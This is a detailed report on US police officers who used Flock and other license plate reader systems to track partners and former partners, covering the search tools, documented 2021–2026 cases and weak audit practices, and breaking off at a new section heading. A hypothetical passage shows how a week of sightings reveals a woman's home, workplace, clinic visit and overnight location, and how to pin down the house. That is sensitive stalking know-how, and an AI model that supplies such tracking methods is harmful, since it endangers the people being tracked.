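# Police officers who used Flock license plate cameras to stalk partners and former partners: the 2026 cases

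## What Flock cameras record and how an officer searches them

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the largest network of automated license plate readers (ALPRs) serving US police. These camera systems photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the plate, place and time. Officers search the stored records for stolen cars, missing people and suspects. By August 2026, investigators and prosecutors had accused 26 officers of using plate readers, mostly Flock's, to spy on a partner, a former partner, a former partner's new companion or a woman the officer wanted to meet. Courts had convicted some of these officers, others were awaiting trial and some faced no charge. The count of 26 comes from a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*.

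Flock began in 2017 with an Android phone in a rainproof box. Garrett Langley, now its chief executive, wanted to protect his Atlanta neighborhood from smash-and-grab thefts. The company then began leasing cameras to towns for around $3,000 each per year, a price small police departments could afford. In August 2026, Flock told the Post that it had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month, and 140,000 active users. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports the same camera count, also from Flock. *Flock Safety*, a profile page on the Governors Highway Safety Association's website, lists more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies as customers, out of roughly 18,000 police agencies in the country.

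These figures all come from the company, but the scan count is at least plausible. It works out to about 5,500 scans per camera per day. In Austin, Texas, police ran 40 fixed Flock cameras on trial in 2024 and estimated 23.6 million scans in the trial's second quarter, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025). That is about 6,500 per camera per day. A scan here means one vehicle passing one camera, so a car that passes the same camera every day is counted every day.

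### From the road to the database

The clearest neutral account of the system comes from a lawsuit that two drivers brought against Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 Flock cameras. The *Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia sets out facts that both sides largely accepted.

A Flock camera on a roadside pole photographs nearly every vehicle passing in one direction, day and night, and software reads the plate. The company trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states and attaches a confidence score to every reading, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). The software also records the vehicle's make, type, color and distinguishing features, such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker, which Flock calls the "Vehicle Fingerprint." The camera uploads the image to encrypted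 servers, where it stays searchable for a retention period that was 21 days in Norfolk.

The cameras cover only a small part of the road network, but they are on the few main roads that most people drive. Norfolk's stand in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas, near freeway ramps and on the main routes into and out of the city. They photograph vehicles on public roads and cannot follow anyone into a building. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the system photographed the two plaintiffs' cars about 475 and 325 times, and it typically matched each full plate two or three times a day. Neither driver was a suspect in anything, and Norfolk police had never looked up either plate outside the lawsuit.

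### What an officer types and what comes back

To run a plate search, an officer logs in through a website or phone app and enters a plate, and the system returns where and when cameras recorded it. The City of Orange's *Flock Training Outline*, which police in Orange, California, use to teach the system, describes each field on the search screen. Officers can enter a full or partial plate, with a question mark for a character the witness missed. By default, the system shows only matches with at least 75% confidence, but officers can lower that threshold. They also enter a search reason, which in Orange should be a report number, a call number or a description of the investigation.

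Results appear as cards, one per sighting. An officer who expands a card sees how many times cameras have recorded that plate. From there, the officer can open a "Lookup" tool, which the outline recommends for finding a vehicle's travel patterns. The trainer tells officers to select "All Cameras" before running it. A separate tab shows cameras and alerts on a map.

A user can search without a plate number, either by vehicle features alone or by calling up every photograph that one camera took during a chosen period. Fortune (2026) reported in August that officers can also describe a car in ordinary words and search for it across thousands of jurisdictions at once.

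A deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with a California plate on the highway and looked it up in Flock. The deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the search reason, although the judge found that the deputy then knew nothing about the car except where its plate came from, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). That one search returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Flock records each search in an audit log, but the log did not delay the results.

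### What a week of sightings gives away

Such a list is useful to someone with a personal motive. Suppose an officer searches a former girlfriend's plate on a Sunday and sees that she passed cameras 18 times in the past week, which is in line with the rate in Norfolk.

| When | Camera | Sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Friday, about 7:40 am | Mill Road, leaving a subdivision | 5 |
| Monday to Friday, about 8:05 am | Route 9, at the turn into an office park | 5 |
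| Monday to Thursday, about 5:45 pm | Mill Road, entering the subdivision | 4 |
| Wednesday, 10:14 am and 11:32 am | Hospital Drive, toward a clinic and then away from it | 2 |
| Friday, 7:08 pm | Birch Lane, entering a subdivision across town | 1 |
| Saturday, 9:25 am | Birch Lane, leaving it | 1 |

Each line reveals little on its own, but together the Mill Road sightings show where she lives, even if she moved there to get away from him. The Route 9 sightings show where she works and when she arrives. On Wednesday she left work for a little over an hour to go to a clinic. On Friday she didn't come home, and the two Birch Lane sightings suggest where she slept.

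The camera photo places her car on Birch Lane but doesn't show which house she went to. To find the house, the officer can check the other cars the camera photographed on Friday evening for one that arrived just before or after hers. He can then look up that car's registration in a separate state database to get the owner's name and address. He could also drive to Birch Lane and look for her car.

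The places in the example are realistic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported cases, some proven and some only alleged, involving a clinic, a day care center and the road to a supermarket.

Courts have asked how completely the cameras record a person's movements, because the answer bears on whether police need a warrant. In Norfolk, on days when cameras photographed the plaintiffs' cars more than once, the photographs were on average 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart. Those gaps make it hard for a stranger to reconstruct someone's life, but they matter much less to a former partner, who already knows the person's car, friends and usual week, and may need only one unexpected sighting.

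### How one search reaches thousands of networks

Each agency controls the data from its own cameras and chooses whom to share it with. According to Flock Safety, an agency can share with one other department, with every agency within a set radius such as 10 miles, with agencies across its state, or with nobody. It can also join National Lookup, a nationwide pool. Private customers can also give police access to their cameras. Norfolk's officers had access to 43 cameras operated by third parties, in addition to the city's own 176.

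Police departments differ in how they share camera data. When Austin's auditor compared large departments in 2025, Dallas, Fort Worth and Houston all allowed sharing over Flock, while Austin released data only on request and under a non-disclosure agreement. Under a Virginia statute, Norfolk police have shared their camera data only with other agencies in the state since July 2025. One police chief said he had not known that his department had opted into nationwide lookup, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

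Because agencies share their cameras, an officer in a small town can search far beyond it. In May 2025, a sheriff's office in Texas ran a single search across 83,000 cameras for a woman who authorities said had self-administered an abortion. Sanders recounts that the search included cameras in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies were trying to get her to a hospital. In Virginia, thousands of outside agencies searched residents' driving histories more than 7 million times in twelve months, according to local reporting cited by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). So a woman who moves away from an officer, even to another state, may still drive past cameras he can search.

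### What a hot list adds

A plate search covers past records, while a hot list triggers an alert whenever a camera records a plate on it. The system compares each plate with the list as the car passes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The best-known list comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center and covers stolen vehicles and missing people, among other categories. When a plate matches, users immediately receive the date, time and location. An officer is then supposed to confirm the plate by eye before stopping anyone.

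Agencies can also build custom hot lists that can hold any plate a user enters. A Flock Safety brochure shows sample alerts for a stolen car, a missing child, and a suspended student entering a campus. Adding a plate is harder at some agencies than at others. Norfolk's authorized users can create custom lists themselves. Austin made officers justify each plate on a form and approved 20 of 27 requests during the first three quarters of its trial. Those 20 entries produced 193 hits.

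An officer who is tracking someone can add the person's license plate to a custom hot list instead of searching for it repeatedly. The system then notifies the officer when a camera detects the plate.

### Who gets a login, and on what terms

The police agency decides who can use the system. Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025), one version of the company's license, allows any of the customer's employees, agents or contractors to be users. Each user sets up a personal ID with a work email address and may not share the password. The customer is responsible for everything its users do. Agencies also write their own rules on access and use. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, must tie each search to a case number, warrant number, dispatch number or other unique identifier, and supervisors can review the searches afterwards, according to the City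 of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*

Once logged in, an officer can generally run a search without a supervisor's approval or a judge's warrant. The legal reason goes back to a 1983 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Knotts*, which held that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. If there is no such expectation, looking up those movements does not count as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures.

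The Supreme Court limited that reasoning in 2018. In *Carpenter v. United States*, it found that police had invaded a man's privacy by obtaining months of his phone location records without a warrant, because such records can reveal all of a person's movements. Judges now have to decide how close a camera network comes to that. The Norfolk court accepted in January 2026 that plate readers could one day become that invasive, but held that Norfolk's had not. In October a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled the other way in the Tulsa case and threw out the evidence, and in November a federal judge in Alabama rejected the Oklahoma judge's reasoning. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) sees recent decisions as turning against the cameras. While the law remains unsettled, the software lets officers search without a warrant. A Flock spokesman told the Post that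 the company could not require warrants and was not responsible for doing so.

Flock Safety's agreement with the city of Monroe, Washington, limits use of the service to a "Permitted Purpose", which covers fighting crime, gathering evidence for police work and "bona fide investigations". A police contract that Flock Safety posted in July 2026 has the same clause (Flock Safety, 2026). Checking on a former partner is plainly not a permitted purpose. But the clause is a promise that the agency makes to Flock, and an officer can break it by typing in a plate. Flock may suspend users who do this, but only if someone notices the misuse.

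On August 21, 2026, Flock made the rule more explicit in new standard terms, which forbid customers and their users from using the service to stalk or harass anyone. The terms also let Flock suspend access on reasonable suspicion, without first establishing a violation. They do not apply to agencies that signed standalone agreements (Haley, 2026, *Building on Trust*).

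## The 18 officers counted in June 2026 and the best-documented cases

In June 2026, the technology news site TechSpot reported that authorities had arrested, fired or investigated at least 18 police officers for allegedly using Flock data to stalk former partners. TechSpot described the number too narrowly, because the original count also included cases involving current partners, strangers and plate readers that Flock did not make.

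TechSpot credited local and national news reports and named one outlet, 404 Media. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* begins with a Florida officer, Jarmarus Brown, and cites "more than a dozen cases." Tom's Hardware's summary of that article, *Several police officers arrested for using controversial Flock AI license plate reader*, gives the figure of 18 and attributes it to "investigators."

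These investigators were probably not detectives, because *US Police Are Using AI Surveillance Cameras to Stalk Partners and Exes* (Hymer, 2026) credited the same number to the Institute for Justice (IJ), a law firm that is suing to require warrants for plate searches. TechSpot also said the investigators believe many incidents go unreported or end in an informal warning. IJ similarly wrote of its own list that some cases "likely get resolved quietly."

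The institute compiles the running list, called the IJ tally here, from media reports and public records. Its lawyers represent the drivers who sued Norfolk, so it has an interest in showing that officers misuse the cameras. But readers can check the entries, and court or disciplinary records support its summaries of the five cases described below.

### What the number covered

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* counts officers who allegedly used any make of plate reader to track current partners, former partners or strangers who caught their eye in public. It leaves out cases that do not conclusively involve a romantic interest, but it does not require a charge or a conviction.

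By November 2026 the tally had grown to dozens of cases, and it did not mark which ones were among the 18 counted in June. Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of No One, Cops Are Using ALPR Cameras* reprinted an earlier version in full, with 14 cases. That version dates from April 2026 or later, because it mentions a guilty plea from that month. All 14 cases are still on the tally, so they were almost certainly among the 18.

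The other four are harder to identify. According to Tom's Hardware, 404 Media's article covered cases in Missouri and Georgia, and neither state appears among the 14. Two later entries could be among the four. In Greene County, Missouri, the sheriff's office fired a lieutenant whom prosecutors charged over hundreds of alleged searches. In Braselton, Georgia, state agents arrested the police chief, Michael Steffman, in November 2025, and he died before trial.

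The table below lists the 14 known cases and their latest reported outcomes. Most outcomes come from the IJ tally and The Philadelphia Inquirer. The search count for the Idaho sheriff comes from camera logs that a local television station obtained, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife’s vehicle*. The count for the Kenosha deputy comes from the criminal complaint, according to FOX6 News' *Flock misuse, former Kenosha County deputy charged*.

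| Place, officer and year | Searches alleged | Whose plates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westmoreland County, Pennsylvania (McSherry), 2021 | Not reported | Estranged wife, other relatives | Pleaded guilty; about 11 months in jail |
| Kechi, Kansas (Heiar), 2022 | Not reported | Estranged wife | Pleaded guilty; probation |
| Sedgwick, Kansas (Nygaard), 2023 | 228 | Ex-girlfriend, her new boyfriend | Left his post; lost his certification |
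| Costa Mesa, California (Josett), 2023 | Not reported | Woman he was having an affair with, her other romantic interests | Pleaded guilty, April 2026 |
| Riverside County, California (Vanny), 2024 | Not reported | Friend of his ex-fiancée | Convicted by a jury; six years in prison |
| Orange City, Florida (Brown), 2024 | 108 | Girlfriend, two of her relatives | Pleaded no contest; probation |
| Shelby County, Tennessee (Gordon), 2024 | More than 100 | Ex-wife | Relieved of duty |
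| Louisville, Kentucky (Cedeno), 2025 | Hundreds | Ex-partner, her friends | Charged with several felonies |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin (Ayala), 2025 | 179 | Woman he was dating, her ex-boyfriend | Pleaded guilty; probation |
| Jerome County, Idaho (Oppedyk), 2025 | More than 700 | Wife | No charge; retired April 2026 |
| Kenosha County, Wisconsin (McGrath), 2025 | 16 or 17 | Fellow deputy he was involved with | Resigned; charged August 2026 |
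| Menasha, Wisconsin (Morales), 2025 | 5 to 7 | Ex-girlfriend | Pleaded no contest; six months in jail |
| Bonner Springs, Kansas (Rector), 2025 | Not reported | Estranged wife, two men | Charged, spring 2026 |
| Monroe County, Florida (Roman), 2026 | Not reported | Woman he had met on a TV set | Arrested and charged, March 2026 |

Only ten of these 14 officers are known to have used Flock. The Monroe County deputy used Guardian. He put a young actress's car on a watch list, much like a Flock hot list, and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her, according to a police report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In Pennsylvania, McSherry texted his wife a screenshot from a Flock competitor's system. The IJ tally lists the Bonner Springs case under Flock, but the Inquirer identifies the system as ELSAG, made by the security contractor Leonardo. The make of the system used in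 Shelby County is unknown.

Not all the targets were former partners. At least five of the 14 officers allegedly searched for someone they were still involved with, and the Monroe County deputy barely knew the woman he followed. The earliest case dates from 2021, which is longer ago than TechSpot's phrase "in recent months" implies.

Five of the officers are worth following in detail, because court or disciplinary records show how they used the system and what happened afterwards.

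### Victor Heiar, Kechi, Kansas

Victor Heiar, a police lieutenant in the small city of Kechi, outside Wichita, used Flock to follow his estranged wife in 2022. One morning, when she drove their children to her father's house for breakfast, Heiar began texting her, demanding to know where she had taken them. He later described the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday. He also described the children's day care center, which she had hidden from him out of fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer drew this account from her police interview and the text messages.

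She told a friend that she was scared and thought Heiar was somehow tracking her. The friend then asked a Wichita police officer how someone could get a protection from stalking order, according to a press release from the Sedgwick County District Attorney (2023). That question started the case, and Wichita police, a different department from Heiar's, arrested him on October 26, 2022.

On April 5, 2023, Heiar pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking, both misdemeanors. The judge imposed 24 months in jail but granted him 18 months' probation instead. Kechi fired him. The Kansas Commission on Peace Officers' Standards and Training revoked his police certification on August 29, 2023, according to its *Dispositions by Date* (2024). Neither the district attorney's release nor the commission's short summary of the case gives the number of searches he ran.

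### Lee Nygaard, Sedgwick, Kansas

The commission did publish numbers in the case of Lee Nygaard, police chief of the small city of Sedgwick. Nygaard ran his ex-girlfriend's plate 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times. TechSpot places the searches of her plate between June and October 2023, which is about one a day. KSCPOST's *Integrity Bulletin* (2025), which summarizes disciplinary cases without naming officers, gives the same two figures.

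Nygaard also followed the couple in a police vehicle. Once he drove after them beyond the city limits, interrupted them during an intimate moment and told his ex-girlfriend to get back to town. On other occasions he followed them to "keep tabs." He first claimed that the searches had a legitimate police purpose, then admitted that his feelings and jealousy were involved. The bulletin does not identify who discovered the searches. As chief, Nygaard had no superior within the department to question them.

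According to TechSpot, the IJ tally and IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, Nygaard resigned, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the allegations led to "his firing." The three accounts of a resignation may not be independent, since TechSpot and IBTimes UK were both writing about cases on the IJ tally. Resignation is still more likely. The commission revoked Nygaard's certification on August 13, 2024, months after the searches ended, and the Inquirer may have confused that decision with his departure.

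The commission cited "unlawful acts concerning computers" among its grounds for revoking Nygaard's certification. This is a licensing body's finding, not a conviction, and the commission's summary of his case mentions no criminal charge. Its summary of Heiar's case, in KSCPOST's *Integrity Bulletin* (2024), notes that a court had found Heiar guilty.

### Jarmarus Brown, Orange City, Florida

Jarmarus Brown, a police officer in Orange City, began a relationship with a woman in late 2023 that lasted about ten months. She told detectives he soon became controlling. She said he demanded her location, insisted she stay on the phone with him and sat in his patrol car outside her workplace. She once found an Apple AirTag tracker in a wallet he had given her, and he told her he had put it there in case she lost the wallet. These details come from the sheriff's arrest affidavit of February 4, 2025,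 as reported in the Miami Herald's *Cop stalks girlfriend, runs her license plate 70 times in 7 months*.

When Orange City police audited Brown's account, they found 108 searches over seven months in 2024. He had run the woman's plate 69 times, her mother's 24 times and another relative's 15 times. 404 Media and the Miami Herald both cite the affidavit, but 404 Media identifies this relative as her father and the Herald as her brother. The copy used in ClickOrlando's *‘Dumb as hell:’ Orange City officer accused of stalking woman* (2025) had the owners' identities blacked out, so it is unclear which is right. TechSpot wrongly attributed more than 100 searches to the plate of an ex-girlfriend alone, and she was still his girlfriend for much of that time.

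Brown called her on FaceTime and showed her footage, on his work laptop, of her car driving through an intersection. Investigators also recorded an allegation that he once went to her apartment, grabbed her and reminded her that he carried a gun. He allegedly replied "The police are already here" when she threatened to call the police.

At least one colleague knew about the searches. While he and Brown sat in their patrol cars, he noticed a plate reader image of the woman's car on Brown's screen. He told Brown to stop running her plate because Brown could get in trouble, and Brown said he knew and would stop. Brown had also invited the colleague on a "stakeout" to find her car. After the relationship ended, the colleague told the woman, who was his friend, that Brown had been tracking her.

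On November 8, 2024, she reported Brown to the Seminole County Sheriff's Office, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida police officer allegedly stalked woman's travels using license plate readers*. Orange City put him on paid leave that month, and on December 3 it asked the Volusia County Sheriff's Office to investigate. Brown told a detective that he had run his girlfriend's plate only ten times, for safety, but the audit log showed 69 searches. He called his conduct "dumb as hell" but also complained that she had been doing "suspicious things," such as refusing to share her location.

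Deputies arrested Brown in the first week of February 2025 on charges of misdemeanor stalking and unauthorized computer access. TechSpot reported that the arrest was "in February," which reads as though it meant February 2026. Orange City had already notified him that he would be dismissed on February 7 unless he appealed, and CrimeOnline's *Florida Cop Charged With Using Police Database, Cameras to Stalk Girlfriend* (2025) reported that he apparently did not.

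Brown pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers, which means he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. About 18 months after his arrest, a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $618 fine. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that he was sentenced "this month". Its article mentions no conviction for stalking.

### Josue Ayala, Milwaukee, Wisconsin

Milwaukee police officer Josue Ayala ran the plates of two people 179 times while on duty between March 26 and May 26, 2025. The two had been a couple, and after they broke up the woman began dating Ayala. CBS 58's *MPD officer criminally charged, accused of using license plate recognition system* reports 124 searches of one plate and 55 of the other, citing the criminal complaint.

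Madison365's *Milwaukee police officer charged with using Flock cameras to keep tabs* reports 124 searches of Ayala's partner's plate and 55 of her ex-boyfriend's, as does the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026) reverses the figures, probably by mistake, since a later CNN report based on court documents also gives 124 for the partner. That would be an average of two searches of her plate a day for two months. Milwaukee police required a reason for each search, and Ayala typed only "investigation" each time.

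Ayala's searches came to light through Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects released audit logs. The ex-boyfriend looked up his own plate there and found many searches of it, as well as more than 100 searches of his former girlfriend's plate. The police learned of the allegation from him in December 2025, more than six months after the last search in the complaint. The chief suspended Ayala and ordered internal affairs to conduct a criminal investigation, according to a Milwaukee Police Department statement (2026). One of the detectives involved, Tehrangi Chapman, later faced charges of misusing Flock himself.

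News accounts of the complaint do not describe Ayala confronting either person with what he found. After the woman learned of the searches, she petitioned for a restraining order, calling them "continual, repetitive, obsessive behavior" and writing that she lived in a "constant state of fear and unease," The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. She also told the court that he had tracked her long after their relationship ended, according to TMJ4's *Former Milwaukee officer pleads guilty to misdemeanor for stalking ex-girlfriend*. The other victim was a fellow Milwaukee police officer.

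Prosecutors charged Ayala on February 24, 2026, with attempted misconduct in public office. They had agreed to file a misdemeanor instead of a felony if he resigned. He resigned on March 4, hours before his first court appearance, where he pleaded not guilty, as The Marshall Project (2026) reported that week. TechSpot's account places his arrest and the charge after his resignation, but the charge came first.

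Ayala changed his plea to guilty on June 11, under a second agreement in which prosecutors would recommend only a fine. The same month, a court commissioner granted restraining orders to both victims. On July 15 the judge went beyond the recommended fine and sentenced Ayala to a suspended jail term, one year's probation and a $500 fine. TMJ4's *Former Milwaukee police officer gets probation for misusing license plate-reader technology* reports that she had read a victim's impact statement and said that it mortified her.

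### Cristian Morales, Menasha, Wisconsin

Cristian Morales ran far fewer searches than Ayala, but used them to check on a pregnancy. The Menasha Police Department hired him in March 2025, seven months after the Outagamie County Sheriff's Office let him resign instead of firing him over his performance. Pulley (2026), in *Menasha PD hired a wandering officer. Now he's been arrested*, reports that the sheriff's office had flagged his departure in a state database that police agencies use for background checks. The recorded problems included dangerous driving and phone use on duty, but not stalking.

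Morales's ex-girlfriend said they broke up in September 2025 after more than a year together. Between October 7 and October 14, Morales ran five searches that matched her vehicles. *Menasha officer sentenced for abusing Flock as statewide reckoning continues* (Holmes, 2026) cites the same complaint for seven off-duty searches, which may include some that did not match her cars. Each search covered between 15,234 and 92,702 cameras. Morales ran them from his home in Appleton and told investigators he had used his own phone. He entered "welfare" as the search reason, as though he were checking on someone's safety.

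Morales was allegedly trying to find out whether the woman had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy, according to an investigator's affidavit that The Philadelphia Inquirer obtained. He texted her that he had verified she had not gone there, and added, "You continue to lie." He then contacted the clinic to try to get her medical records, confronted her at home and called her up to 19 times a day, according to the affidavit.

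Flock records could not have verified this, because she could have reached the clinic by a road without cameras or in someone else's car. Morales treated a gap in the records as proof that she was lying.

She told an investigator with the Appleton police, rather than Morales's department, that she believed he was using Flock to check whether she was where she said she would be. The investigator reviewed Morales's Flock account and found the searches. Appleton police arrested Morales in January 2026 on suspicion of stalking, and prosecutors charged him with felony misconduct in public office. He admitted the searches and blamed "desperation, and bad judgment, combined with a lack of sleep." He resigned that month and pleaded not guilty in February.

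The court scheduled a trial for July and later for August, but it never took place. Morales pleaded no contest on August 17, 2026. Prosecutors and the defense jointly recommended three months in jail, but Judge Mark Schroeder imposed six. He added three years' probation and a $250 fine, and barred Morales from police work and from using Flock, according to WTAQ's *Judge rejects plea deal, gives ex-Menasha officer 6 months for tracking ex* (2026). Before the sentencing, the woman told the court about repeated physical abuse and the fear the tracking had caused her. Schroeder called Morales an "oathbreaker" who had abused his powers within a year of being sworn in.

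Two days later Morales asked to leave jail while he appealed. His lawyer argued that the appeal would outlast the sentence and pointed to another officer who had searched Flock more often and received a lighter penalty. Schroeder agreed about the timing but refused, noting that the other officer's offense was a misdemeanor, while Morales had a felony conviction (Charniak, 2026, *Former officer denied bid to stay out of jail during appeal*).

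### Repeated searches, relatives' plates and messages

The four officers whose search counts are known each searched the same plate repeatedly. Nygaard searched his ex-girlfriend's about once a day, Ayala his girlfriend's about twice a day, and Brown his girlfriend's roughly every three days. None of these women was a suspect whose car an investigator might have reason to look for that often. Morales's five to seven searches would hardly stand out in a busy officer's history, so the number of searches is a poor guide to the harm they did.

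In eight of the 14 cases in the table, the officer allegedly also searched for the woman's relatives, friends, or current, former or suspected partners. Those searches can help an officer track her when she is driving her mother's car or riding in her boyfriend's. Some of the women interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's investigation had started driving relatives' cars to try to avoid the cameras, but an officer already searching the family's plates would see those cars too.

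Heiar, Brown and Morales used texts or videos to tell the women what they had found, and Nygaard confronted his ex-girlfriend in person. McSherry, the Pennsylvania officer, sent his wife a screenshot of her plate in the search results with the message "Plate readers dont lie." These disclosures were often part of the abuse. Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the Post that an abuser wants to "seem omniscient and omnipotent," and that a victim only has to believe he could be watching at any moment.

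But the messages also exposed the officers. The women in the Heiar, Brown and Morales cases suspected tracking because the men knew too much or showed them too much, and their suspicions led to the investigations. Ayala is not known to have told anyone about his searches, which were discovered only because the ex-boyfriend happened to check a public website. An officer who searched just as often, told no one and worked for a department that released no logs would have been much less likely to appear on the June list.

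## Why logged searches went unnoticed

Flock's software recorded each of these searches as the officer ran it. Investigators could later count Ayala's searches and date Morales's to the day, but nobody had acted on the records before then. In other cases the delay was much longer. In Haines City, Florida, an officer allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer now under indictment allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Both cases appear in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which, unlike IJ's tally of stalking cases, also covers wrongful stops and other misuse.

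Flock released Audit Assistance, its software for flagging unusual searches, in April 2026. Before then, a person had to open the log, notice something odd and be able to act on it.

### What an audit log holds and who can read it

An audit log is in effect a spreadsheet with one row per search.

| Field | What it holds | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The login that ran the search | Which officer to ask |
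| Time | The date and hour | Whether the officer was on duty |
| Plate | The plate the officer looked up | Whether the same car keeps coming up |
| Search reason | What the officer entered | The claimed purpose |
| Case code | A case number, if the officer gave one | Which police file to compare the search with |
| Reach | The number of networks and cameras covered | How widely the officer looked |

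These fields can reveal a stalker even without the reason for the search. Michael Steffman, the Georgia police chief who died before trial, ran many of his alleged searches between midnight and 4 a.m., The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Each agency can read the log of its own officers' searches. It also gets a network audit, which lists each search of its cameras by outside users. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes entries that give the time, the stated reason and the number of networks and cameras searched. The Florida wildlife officers in that article searched more than 5,000 networks at a time, so one search could appear in thousands of network audits.

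That lets thousands of agencies object in principle, but an outside agency can do little with the entry. It doesn't know the officer, can't see the other department's case files and may receive hundreds of thousands of such entries a month. Speaking from the receiving agency's perspective, Dave Maass, director of investigations at EFF, told the Wisconsin Examiner: "how am I to know if this is a legitimate search or not?" (*Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions*, 2025). Flock has since made the entries in network audits vaguer, according to 404 Media.

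Drivers get no notice when an officer searches for their plates. The public can see a search log only if an agency releases it, usually in response to a records request, and many agencies have released nothing. Flock runs the system that produces the logs, but its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Forbes in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." That left only the officer's own department with both the log and the means to check it.

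### Reasons too vague to check

The search reason field is meant to show whether a search was proper, but officers often put almost nothing in it. While suing Norfolk, the Institute for Justice obtained records of 230,000 searches over two years. The three most common entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," made up nearly a third of them. "Stolen" suggests a type of crime, but "inv" is presumably short for investigation, and "cj" may mean criminal justice, which would cover any police work. One Norfolk officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

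The advocacy group DeFlock Joplin asked police in Joplin, Missouri, for their logs. It reported that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs," and that officers had linked less than 3% to a criminal case. A Joplin officer, Kenneth Andersen, resigned in October 2025 over hundreds of allegedly improper searches of one plate. Prosecutors later charged him, and investigators said he had used police databases to monitor several girlfriends.

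Police across the country enter vague reasons for their searches. Maass described an audit of 11.4 million Flock searches over six months, in which the only reason entered for 14.5% was "investigation." That is about 1.65 million searches, or some 9,000 a day. Another 22,743 entries had only dots.

The institute, DeFlock Joplin and EFF all campaign against the way police use these cameras, so they had a motive to look for bad entries. But a Wisconsin Examiner reporter who was not suing over the cameras found the same problem in the Waukesha County sheriff's department's searches from January 2024 to July 2025. More than 6,700 searches gave only "investigation," or a misspelling or abbreviation of it, as the reason. Deputies had entered "f" 806 times, and other entries included "cooch," "freddy" and "hunt."

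A sheriff's spokesman, Lt. Nicholas Wenzel, said these terms related to real investigations, some still active, and declined to explain them. He also pointed out that "investigation" covers many proper uses, from missing people to catalytic converter thefts. That breadth makes the entry useless for catching misuse. Ayala typed "investigation" for all of his searches, but officers looking for stolen cars type it too. A reviewer would have to check the case file to tell the searches apart.

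Wenzel said department policy requires deputies to document their Flock use in their reports. A case number would link a logged search to a report, but that column was blank in the released data, and agencies could choose at the time whether to require it. Wenzel also said the department had audited its own Flock use and had never disciplined or retrained anyone over it. The Institute for Justice lists a May 2025 allegation that several deputies in the same county searched for one man's car more than 100 times after he filed a complaint against one of them. If that allegation is true, the department's audits missed it.

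Some of the vagueness is deliberate. 404 Media reported that as reporters began requesting the logs, authorities advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. This was meant to keep the public from learning what police were doing, but supervisors who read the same entries can't learn any more from them.

### Reasons that were false

A more detailed reason for a search helps only if it is true. Skylar Thompson, a sheriff's deputy in Jackson County, Indiana, allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times between December 31, 2025, and August 2, 2026, an average of over nine times a day. He entered "city planning/traffic analysis" as the reason, although prosecutors say the department had never assigned him either task, according to WRGA's *Ex-Indiana deputy charged with felony for allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026).

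The traffic study Thompson gave as his reason should have been easy to doubt, because such a study would not require searches for one private car and his supervisors knew his duties. Asking a colleague would have been enough to check the entry. The department eventually found the searches in an internal audit and asked the state police to investigate.

Thompson turned himself in on August 31, 2026. He faces a felony count of official misconduct and a misdemeanor count of fraud. The Institute for Justice says the department fired him, but WRGA reports that he resigned on the day the department confronted him, then drove to his girlfriend's home and told her what he had done.

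Asad Zahir, a patrol officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly gave a more believable reason. According to court records, he searched 2,048 times between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to the mother of his child. He recorded the searches as a drug or narcotics investigation, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, a CNN report. Officials said the woman was not under a drug investigation and had no history of drug offenses.

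"Narcotics" looks like an ordinary entry in a patrol officer's log. To discover that it was false, a reviewer would have had to look up the plate's owner and check whether any drug case mentioned her. Nobody did so until Flock's software flagged the searches on August 24, more than three months after the last search that police have dated. Police arrested Zahir the next day. He faces charges of official misconduct and unlawful access to a computer.

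Morales's "welfare" entries were believable in the same way. Officers who lie about a search tend to cite routine police work, and a rule requiring a specific reason for every search would not have stopped any of these entries.

### Who checked the logs, and how often

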